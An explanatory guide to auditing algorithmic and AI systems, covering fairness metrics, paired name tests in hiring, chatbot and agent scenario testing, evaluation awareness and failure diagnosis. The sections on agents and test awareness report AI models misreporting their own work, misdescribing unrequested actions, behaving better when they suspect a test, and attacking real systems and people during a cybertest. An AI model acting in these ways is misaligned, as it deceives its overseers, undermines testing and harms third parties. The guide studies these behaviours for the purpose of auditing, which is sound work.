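The proofs treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the system will classify them. An authority could then equalize the base rates and satisfy both equal error rates and equal reliability. But if compliance is systematically harder for one group, the authority would have to set different stakes for each group, such as a bigger reward or penalty, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

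### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should depend on whom a mistake harms. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives longer sentences to people with a high-risk label. If the label adds 12 months, then in the middle column above, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.4 months more in group A than in group B (12 × 11.4%). The false positive rate measures this harm directly. For a medical test that gets sick people into treatment, the false negative rate matters more, because it is the share of sick people the test misses.

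Calibration matters most when a judge or doctor sees the score and makes the decision. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge or doctor who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently.

For hiring, auditors usually have to rely on selection rates. Nobody finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so auditors can't calculate either error rate from the employer's records. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many studies compare only selection rates for this reason, and recommends checking for differences in base rates before interpreting selection rates. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a suitable goal for employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

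Recorded outcomes may be biased. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, so differences in patrolling may explain part of a gap in recorded reoffending between groups. Hiring data have the same weakness. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research on age discrimination in which equalising the base rates in the data made hiring models look fair by the usual measures, but a gap of ten percentage points appeared once the researchers corrected the biased outcomes used for testing.

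Whichever measure the auditor chooses, it makes sense to publish the others too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports several, since a developer who publishes only one can hide whatever got worse as that measure improved.

### Paired tests

Group statistics can't show whether software reacts to race or to something correlated with it, such as experience, but a paired test can, at least in part. As in the matched-résumé experiments, the auditor submits two applications that differ in only one attribute, usually the name, and compares the results.

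*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this method to language models that assess job candidates. It uses 6,006 real job advertisements and four pairs of invented candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and sex, but one has a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect, because the auditor can ignore pairs in which both candidates got the same result. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate passes and *c* the number in which only the Black candidate does, then *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, both candidates pass in 500, neither passes in 400, only the white candidate passes in 65 and only the Black candidate passes in 35. Then *z* is 30/10, or 3.0, which is strong evidence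 that the name matters. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared the 565 white candidates who passed with the 535 Black candidates who did, *z* would be only 1.3. The impact ratio would be 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

The design of a test can make a system appear biased when it isn't. *Beyond the Name* (2026) asked nine language models to compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose a winner, they overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first, and the results showed an apparent impact ratio of 0.39. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time and the disparity disappeared. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) likewise estimates that a candidate's place in the list affected rankings about as much as demographic group did, though its data can't show which effect was larger. Auditors should therefore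 run each pair in both orders and use the same response format as the employer. If the employer's software has to pick one candidate, a test that allows ties may miss a preference that matters in practice.

A paired test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. To support a claim of no meaningful bias, the auditor should use an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable effect in advance and tests whether the true effect is smaller. In one experiment on hiring, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* set the limit at 0.067 places in a ranking and could rule out any racial penalty larger than 0.052 places. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews another test, with 30,384 evaluations, that found almost no effect of race or sex in its main conditions and small effects for some models and contexts. That test also included cases with a known bias to show that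 it could detect one. The review concludes that no such result is a "portable fairness certificate", which seems right, since a new model or a change in the instructions could change the result.

### Auditing one decision at a time

Group statistics and paired tests with invented candidates don't identify which real applicants lost out. Barach (2026) proposes a method for this in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The auditor takes a real application, changes the protected attributes and their close substitutes to the values of the most favoured group, and scores it again. The shift is the original score minus the new one, and the auditor flags the decision if the new score would reverse it.

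Suppose the pass mark is 60. One applicant's score rises from 57 to 62 after the change, so the auditor flags the rejection. Another's rises from 30 to 40, a bigger shift, but that applicant would fail either way. The auditor might still count the second case as evidence of bias, but only the first applicant lost an interview because of the bias. An employer that can't reread thousands of rejections can use this method to decide which ones to reconsider.

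On US census data, with high income standing in for a job offer, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people who had lost a favourable decision because of their protected attributes. Reviewing by group membership found 6%. Barach defines a harmed person as one whose outcome changes in this same calculation, so the figures show that the ranking is efficient, but not that it finds everyone whom a court or the applicant would consider a victim of discrimination. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to 0.8, because features that counted as merit, such as education and working hours, were related to sex and race. The results therefore depend on which features the auditor treats as merit and which as substitutes for race.

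### Changing a name does not isolate race

A name can suggest class, age, religion or birthplace as well as race. If software rejects Jamal and accepts Greg, it may be reacting to any of these. Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names from different backgrounds and checking whether the effect persists across them, but no list of names will signal only race.

The opposite and more serious objection is that a name swap holds fixed the other things race influences, such as where people live, which schools they attend and what jobs they get. An employer could pass the test with software that ignores names but marks down applicants from historically Black colleges. Hiding the names doesn't solve this either, since the models in *Beyond the Name* could often infer a candidate's background from other details. Auditors of pymetrics could not have run a name test, because its models scored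 game results, not names. The disparity was visible only in the records of real applicants.

*PopResume* (2026) tries to measure both routes by dividing the total effect of race or sex on a résumé score into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. In one test on résumés of accountants and auditors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a direct effect of +5.3 points for one group and an indirect effect of −4.2, for a total of 1.1. An auditor comparing average scores would have seen a small gap, even though changing only the protected attribute would have revealed a large one. Dividing the effect this way depends on causal assumptions that critics can reasonably dispute.

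*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes another check for biases that cancel out. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, features contribute differently to decisions about different groups, even if the groups' selection rates are equal. This is a good way to find cases worth examining, but some differences may be legitimate, for example if one group has more relevant experience.

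A name test gives good evidence of how a system responds to names, but weaker evidence of how it responds to race. If the test finds a consistent effect, the employer needs to explain it, because a name has no bearing on the work. If it finds no consistent effect, the auditor still needs to check the outcomes of real applicants.

### What a ratio above 0.8 establishes

A ratio above 0.8 means that, among the people counted, a group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the highest group's. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will generally not treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. This is useful to an employer, but a ratio from a small sample is a poor guide to how future applicants will fare. If 34 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men pass, the ratio is 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.22. At these pass rates, each group would need around 3,600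 applicants for the whole interval to be above 0.8.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a system approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, yet the system rejects the second group three times as often. For a service that nearly everyone should get, such as a basic bank account, the auditor should compare rejection rates.

The figures omit people who never applied and disparities at other stages, like those Galdón-Clavell found in Barcelona even though hiring totals were nearly equal. A good ratio also doesn't show that the software can recognise a good candidate, since a tool that selected people by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1 in any large audit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* warns that a model may look neutral for this reason, and recommends testing its competence as well as its bias.

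A ratio below 0.8 is not conclusive either. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it predicts job performance, but is also expected to look for an equally valid alternative with less impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 and good evidence that its test predicts performance may be in a stronger position than one with a ratio of 0.82 and no such evidence.

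## Testing chatbots and agents

Auditors can use selection rates and impact ratios when a system makes decisions they can count. Chatbots produce text instead, and agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. Auditors test both by setting up a realistic scenario, running the system in it and judging what it does.

Judging free text is harder than counting because there is no single correct answer. A reply can be accurate but condescending, or friendly but useless, and what counts as a good reply depends on the product. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that refusing to answer a direct question is a fault in a shopping assistant but may be what a tutoring chatbot should do.

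The same input can also produce different replies, because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't always prevent this. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) turned it off for one model, sent the same request three times and got two different decisions.

People also use chatbots in ways that nobody planned. Lin and colleagues mention a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1. An auditor who tested only intended uses, such as questions about the cars, would probably not have checked whether a customer could get the chatbot to agree to a sale.

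### How to run a scenario test

A scenario test has six steps:

1. Write scenarios from real use.
2. Vary one attribute at a time.
3. Repeat each run.
4. Score the results, using people or a second model.
5. Check the scorer against people.
6. Report the uncertainty.

The best scenarios come from what users ask, so an auditor with access to logs and complaints should start there. Harvey and colleagues suggest that outsiders who can't recruit users take the sample questions that companies publish. A company can hardly call these unrealistic, although they may be easier than the questions people really ask. For an agent, the scenario also needs files, tools and a decision to make, such as whether to heed a warning.

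Testers can vary a single attribute, as in a paired test, but this is harder with whole sentences than with names. Harvey and colleagues examined a well-known set of tweets in African American English that paid online workers had "translated" into standard American English. The workers often made the tweets more formal too, and over 10% of the time the original contained more swear words than the translation. If a model responds worse to the originals, the cause may be the swearing rather than the dialect.

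Auditors need to run each case more than once to tell a difference between groups from the system's ordinary variation between runs. Morla and colleagues calculated that running 36 profiles three times each, or 50 profiles twice each, would detect a shift in one group's scores of half the standard deviation between repeated runs about 97% of the time. The two designs need almost the same number of runs, and they recommend the first because a third run gives a better estimate of this variation.

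People can then score the results against written criteria, or a second model can do it much faster. For an agent, the scorer should read the action log, a step-by-step record of what the agent saw, did and reported, because the agent's own summary may be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 programming tasks with tempting shortcuts. The automatic graders marked some runs as cheating, and they seemed to be wrong based on the model's account of its work. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and the graders were right.

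That case could easily have gone the other way, so the auditor should check both the conversations the scorer flags and those it doesn't. Suppose a second model flags 50 of 1,000 conversations as failures. Reviewers read all 50 and confirm 40, then read a random 200 of the 950 unflagged conversations and find four more failures. That 2% rate suggests 19 missed failures among the 950, for a total of 59. The sample is small, so the number missed could plausibly be from about 5 to 48. The auditor should repeat the check for each group of users, because a scorer that misses more failures in one dialect can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one.

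### How much a clean result rules out

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a test with no failures is the *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. A system with no failures in 1,000 runs could therefore still fail in about 0.3% of conversations, or 30,000 out of ten million.

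| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

*Approximate upper limits at 95% confidence.*

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But an auditor should also expect a clean test from a system with a rare fault. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will show no failures about 90% of the time, while ten million user conversations will include about 1,000 failures.

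The limit is also too low if the scorer misses failures. With a scorer that catches only 80% of them, 1,000 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to about 0.37%, or 37,000 failures. Repeating the same few scenarios doesn't help much either, because an auditor who runs ten scenarios 100 times each learns almost nothing about any scenario beyond those ten.

Few auditors can run and carefully score 300,000 tests, so it makes sense to concentrate on the conversations where a failure would do the most harm. If 1% of the ten million conversations concern self-harm, an auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 realistic test runs on that topic can expect at most about 300 failures among those 100,000 conversations. If the 1,000 runs were spread over all topics, only about ten would concern self-harm.

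### A shopping assistant and English dialects

Harvey and colleagues tried their method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, while it was in beta. They started with questions that Amazon had published and used software to rewrite them in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made all the versions, including the standard American ones, progressively less formal by removing capital letters, removing punctuation and adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality.

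The researchers entered the prompts in Amazon's app by hand, which was slow but tested the whole product. They sent each prompt once because Rufus consistently gave the same reply to repeated prompts. They marked replies that were wrong or uncertain, counting requests for more details as uncertain. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions.

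They traced many of the errors to one point of grammar. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be". When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When an otherwise identical question left it out, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%). This finding is more useful to Amazon than an average score for each dialect, because it shows what to fix. But the 144 prompts were probably versions of only about six questions, so the exact percentages may not hold for other questions.

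The study's main weakness is its rewriting software, which changes grammar but mostly leaves vocabulary alone. Real speakers may write to a chatbot differently. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of bias against text in these dialects, rather than direct evidence of bias against the people who speak them. Many of the Chicano English prompts also came out identical to the originals, so the lack of a significant gap for that dialect is only weak evidence that there is no bias against it.

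They also tested a cheaper method, building a copy of Rufus. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, though they could not confirm that it was genuine. The copy and the real product matched more than 90% of the time on whether their answers expressed uncertainty. Two unrelated systems that each expressed uncertainty 5% of the time would also match about 90% of the time, so the result may be less impressive than it sounds. The copy also had no product information, so it could not have revealed the wrong answers.

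### Do models decide differently for different names?

AgentFairBench tests the decisions models make about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Morla and colleagues gave four models a profile of each person and asked for a yes-or-no decision and a score. They submitted every profile under six names, each suggesting a different combination of gender and white, Black or Hispanic identity. Three of the models were Anthropic's and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked the model to reason first, imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it needed more information. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions. No model used a tool or carried out a multi-step task, so the benchmark covers only part of what an agent does.

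An early draft of the study reported a disparity that was almost entirely noise. The researchers had measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the six groups, which was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are normally further apart than two random numbers are. If scores for an identical application vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs differ by 4.5 points on average, and the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 10.1, so the ratio would be 2.25 even without bias. The final version compares the gap across six groups with the gap across six draws from the noise, and other auditors who compare several groups should do the same.

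The main results cover 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt. In four, all in hiring, scores differed between groups more consistently than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of tests. White men's names got the lowest scores in all four, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Only one of the 34 combinations had an impact ratio below the four-fifths line. When Anthropic's Sonnet model made immediate hiring decisions, it advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. Each of the 24 profiles was run twice, so these rates correspond to 24 and 31 of 48 decisions. A standard z-test on those counts gives a z-score of about 1.4, which is not significant. But that test ignores the pairing, and this combination was also one of the four with a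 consistent difference in scores.

Morla and colleagues are right to be cautious about this result. They selected the 24 profiles themselves, so the profiles don't represent any employer's applicants, and the four-fifths rule doesn't account for sampling error. The ratio and the test of scores use the same profiles, so they don't confirm each other independently. With only five names per group, it is hard to separate the effect of race and sex from that of particular names. The researchers say the low scores for white men's names are the finding they would most expect a replication to overturn.

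For the other 30 combinations, the test, with 24 profiles and two runs, would detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations 98% of the time but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. The hiring results are therefore good evidence against a large bias in these models, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. A full run of 1,080 decisions cost about $2.20 on the cheapest Anthropic model, so a company could afford a much bigger test on its own cases.

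### Auditing the system prompt

Some problems are visible in a product's system prompt before anyone runs a test. Lin and colleagues reviewed 88 products and judged each instruction on eight topics, including honesty about being an AI, privacy and users' control over what the product does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed which instructions protected users and which worked against them. Six trained people then screened its proposals and added instructions it had missed, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts called an instruction problematic only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

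Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight topics. The most common kind of problematic instruction reduced users' control, often by telling a coding assistant or other agent to carry out its plans without asking for confirmation.

The ranking of companies is less convincing than these totals. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product, but an Anthropic model had chosen most of the instructions that people reviewed. The human review makes serious favouritism less likely, but repeating the selection with another company's model would be a better check. Counting protective instructions also favours long prompts. The number of instructions is unclear, since the paper's summary gives 3,249 and its results give 1,818. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed material,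 and companies may have changed them since.

A model may not follow its system prompt, so the prompt is most useful to auditors as a source of scenarios to test. For example, one product's prompt included an instruction to assume that a command had worked if the expected output didn't appear. An auditor could set up a backup that fails without an error message and check whether the agent tells the user that the files are safe.

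### Automated auditors

Anthropic argues that models can now behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to do most of the testing. A person describes a scenario in ordinary language, for example one in which an office assistant comes across signs of fraud. An "auditor" model then converses with the tested model, playing the user and simulating the tools. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse.

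The first comparison using Petri covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. According to Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 misbehaved least often, and deception was more of a problem with Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models reported harmless acts as wrongdoing, apparently because the story sounded suspicious. This matters to a company planning to give such a model access to its email, and a fixed list of questions and answers would probably not have revealed it.

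Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, for a total of 181. Two auditor models ran each scenario once, and three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. In the transcripts, it repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results are more useful for showing how the method works than for choosing a model.

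Each model received 1,086 scores, but they come from only 362 conversations. Even if the judges had found no failures, the calculation above would still allow a failure rate as high as about 0.8% on scenarios of this kind. The scores also can't predict how often ordinary users will encounter a problem, because the scenarios are designed to elicit misbehavior. Anthropic accepts this and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

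Automated auditors make mistakes. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that judges may inherit biases and that some auditor models may accidentally reveal that the conversation is a test. Using judges from three companies should reduce favouritism, though one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, also finished in the top two. Anthropic's account of Petri 2.0 doesn't report comparing the judges' scores with people's, so anyone who uses the tool should reread a sample of transcripts. Automated auditors can also miss faults. The AI investigator in AuditBench often failed to identify a model's hidden behaviour, even with its best tool.

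Anthropic also had an obvious conflict of interest in developing a test that ranked its own models near the top. In May 2026, alongside the release of version 3.0, it transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic no longer leads the tool's development, but whoever runs an audit still chooses the scenarios and the judges, so readers should ask about both.

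### When a model suspects a test

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than usual. This test awareness is now common. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases (UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that found the same ability in two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

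In the worst case, a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes a clean result nearly worthless. If a model passes 1,000 runs but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is in one, and may behave the same way even if it does.

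To estimate how much test awareness matters, an auditor has to measure its effect on behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used the model's internals to look for cases in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The criticism is fair, because the 43% figure alone doesn't show whether the tests made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

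Auditors can check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by telling it about the test in some runs and not in others. When peralice added a line to one scenario identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, rather obvious scenario and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to trust the model with its code.

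Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

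The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark. The models and tasks also differed. Together, the findings suggest that test awareness can bias a result in either direction, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use.

One common response is to make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios to include more ordinary detail and added a model that sends implausible messages back to the auditor model for rewriting. Together, the changes reduced the rate of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. This counts only cases in which a model said it suspected a test, and the researchers have no firm evidence about unspoken suspicion. The changes also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, probably because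 some of them no longer noticed the temptation among the ordinary details. An auditor who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this for better behaviour.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour, even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as artificial. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated replications that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model describes the situation as unreal. A model that dismisses its targets as simulated for invalid reasons in a test could also do so in deployment.

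Testers also compare test results with what happens in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A smaller company can do a basic version of this by removing personal details from a random sample of its agent's action logs and scoring them the same way as test runs. If the agent ignores warnings in one test run in 1,000 but in one real task in 100, the company should rely on the logs and rewrite the test.

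## Finding the cause of a failure

An audit can show that a hiring tool passes fewer women than men without showing why. The fault might be in the program that reads the résumés, the model that scores them, or the pass mark, and each would need a different fix. An engineer who guesses wrong may spend months retraining a model that worked properly.

### The order of diagnosis

Diagnosis works best in this order:

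1. Reproduce the failure.
2. Find the slice where it concentrates. A slice is a subset of cases, defined by shared features, on which the system may fail more often than on average.
3. Locate the stage that introduces it.
4. Write down rival explanations and what each one predicts.
5. Change one thing at a time and compare the results.

To reproduce a failure, the engineer needs the exact input, the version of the system and its settings. For a chatbot, that includes the system prompt and the earlier conversation. One rerun is rarely enough. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in July 2026, the model took actions outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single rerun would show no failure about four times in five, and the engineer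 would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the system failed in 5% of runs, the engineer would need 59.

Suppose that the hiring tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, an impact ratio of 0.75. The engineer divides the applicants by whether they have taken a career break of a year or more:

| | Women who pass | Men who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Career break | 60 of 400 (15%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
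| No career break | 240 of 600 (40%) | 385 of 900 (43%) |
| Everyone | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

*An invented example of a failure that concentrates in one slice.*

Men and women who took a career break pass at equally low rates, but four times as many women took one. If women had taken breaks as rarely as men, 37.5% of them would have passed, so the difference in career breaks accounts for about three-quarters of the gap.

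The engineer still doesn't know which stage penalises career breaks. One program extracts each applicant's years of experience, a model turns the extracted details into a score, and the employer sets the pass mark. To test the first stage, the engineer corrects the extracted years by hand for 100 applicants with breaks and changes nothing else. If their pass rate stays at 15%, the extraction program is probably not to blame. If it rises to 38%, the program causes most of the problem, perhaps because it ignores jobs before the break. In that case, correcting the extracted years for everyone would raise the impact ratio to about 0.93.

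British police chiefs accidentally ran a test like this on their face search when they changed only the threshold. The bias fell, so the threshold was part of the cause.

A search for similar failures can also help identify the stage where a failure arose. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and the company identified three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed, from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as severe.

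All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: biased reasoning that justified their actions, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

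### Searching for slices automatically

The engineer in the hiring example already suspected career breaks, but automated slice discovery is useful for failures that nobody suspects. For records with named fields, such as loan applications, the software tries combinations of fields and ranks the resulting slices by error rate. Photographs and free text have no such fields, so the software first turns each case into a list of numbers, with similar cases getting similar numbers. It then looks for clusters with many errors, and a person or a language model has to work out what the cases in each cluster have in common.

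Tools that search for the slices (subsets) of data a model handles badly can miss many of them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tested their method in 1,235 settings where they already knew which slice the model handled badly. It correctly identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Software that searches for problem slices also raises false alarms, just as testing hundreds of job positions does. Suppose a loan model makes errors on 10% of applicants of every kind, so it has no problem slices. The test set has 200 applicants, each with 20 yes-or-no features. Each pair of features divides the applicants into four slices, for a total of 760. For simplicity, each slice contains 50 applicants. About 2.5% of slices that size will have ten or more errors by chance, at least twice the expected five. The software would therefore report about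 19 slices by mistake.

The best way to catch false slices is to test each reported slice on new cases. With 50 new applicants per slice, on average fewer than one of the 19 false slices would again have ten or more errors. A slice with a true error rate of 30% would reach ten about 96% of the time. The engineer should also report the error rate from the new cases, because the software picked the slice for its high rate in the old ones. Corrections for multiple testing also help, but only if they count every slice the software tried, including the ones it didn't report.

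An engineer can find a real slice of data on which a system fails and still misidentify the cause. Suppose most photographs in a cluster of errors show people wearing hats in bright sunlight. The engineer can test whether the hats or the sunlight explain the errors by collecting pictures of people in hats indoors and of bareheaded people in the sun. Harvey and colleagues similarly varied one feature when they asked Amazon's shopping assistant the same questions with and without the verb "to be".

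People need help working out where a model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people the output of two slice discovery tools and asked them to guess where an object-detection model did badly. The tools helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but participants had trouble turning groups of pictures into hypotheses.

### A wrong target

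A model can predict its target accurately and still cause harm because its developers chose the wrong target. To test for this, the engineer compares the model's scores with both the outcome it learned to predict and the outcome its users care about. If people with equal scores fare equally on the first outcome but not on the second, the choice of target is the likely cause.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that health systems in the United States used to pick patients for extra care. Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to cost about the same, so the software was predicting costs as its developers had trained it to. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that qualified patients for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8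 for white patients.

The software used the predicted cost of care to estimate how much care patients needed. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because access to care is unequal, so a model that predicts cost correctly will underestimate how much care Black patients need.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They got this figure by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The figure therefore measures the size of the problem, and changing the target might raise the share by less.

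To test whether the bias came from what the model was trained to predict, the researchers trained new models on the same patients' records with the same method and changed only the prediction target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of target was a major cause of the bias.

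The manufacturer then found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A model that predicted a combination of health and cost cut this excess to 7,758, the 84% fall in bias that Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* mentions. The calculation used past records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients got extra care.

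New York's insurance and health departments soon told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software was free of racial bias. In 2021 Obermeyer and others published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to list their algorithms and compare what each one predicts with what it should ideally predict. This check doesn't require access to a model's internals, but it does require data on the ideal outcome, which employers usually lack for rejected applicants.

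### Training data

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that face-analysis companies had trained their products on too few darker-skinned women, but they had no way to check. A company could check by adding pictures of darker-skinned women and retraining. It should also retrain a second copy with the same number of extra pictures of other people, because more data of any kind might improve the model.

Retraining a large model for every suspicion is expensive. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted a method from statistics that estimates what retraining would do:

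influence = −*g* · *H*⁻¹*t*

Here *g* describes how the error on the output being investigated would change if the engineer adjusted each of the model's weights slightly, and *t* describes the same for one training example. *H* measures how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change. A positive result means that emphasizing the example more in training would increase the error on that output. The engineer calculates this for every training example and inspects the ones with the largest values.

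Koh and Liang tested the method on a simple model that predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The new model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. When the researchers traced one of these mistakes, they found that each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, which would show an engineer which records to check.

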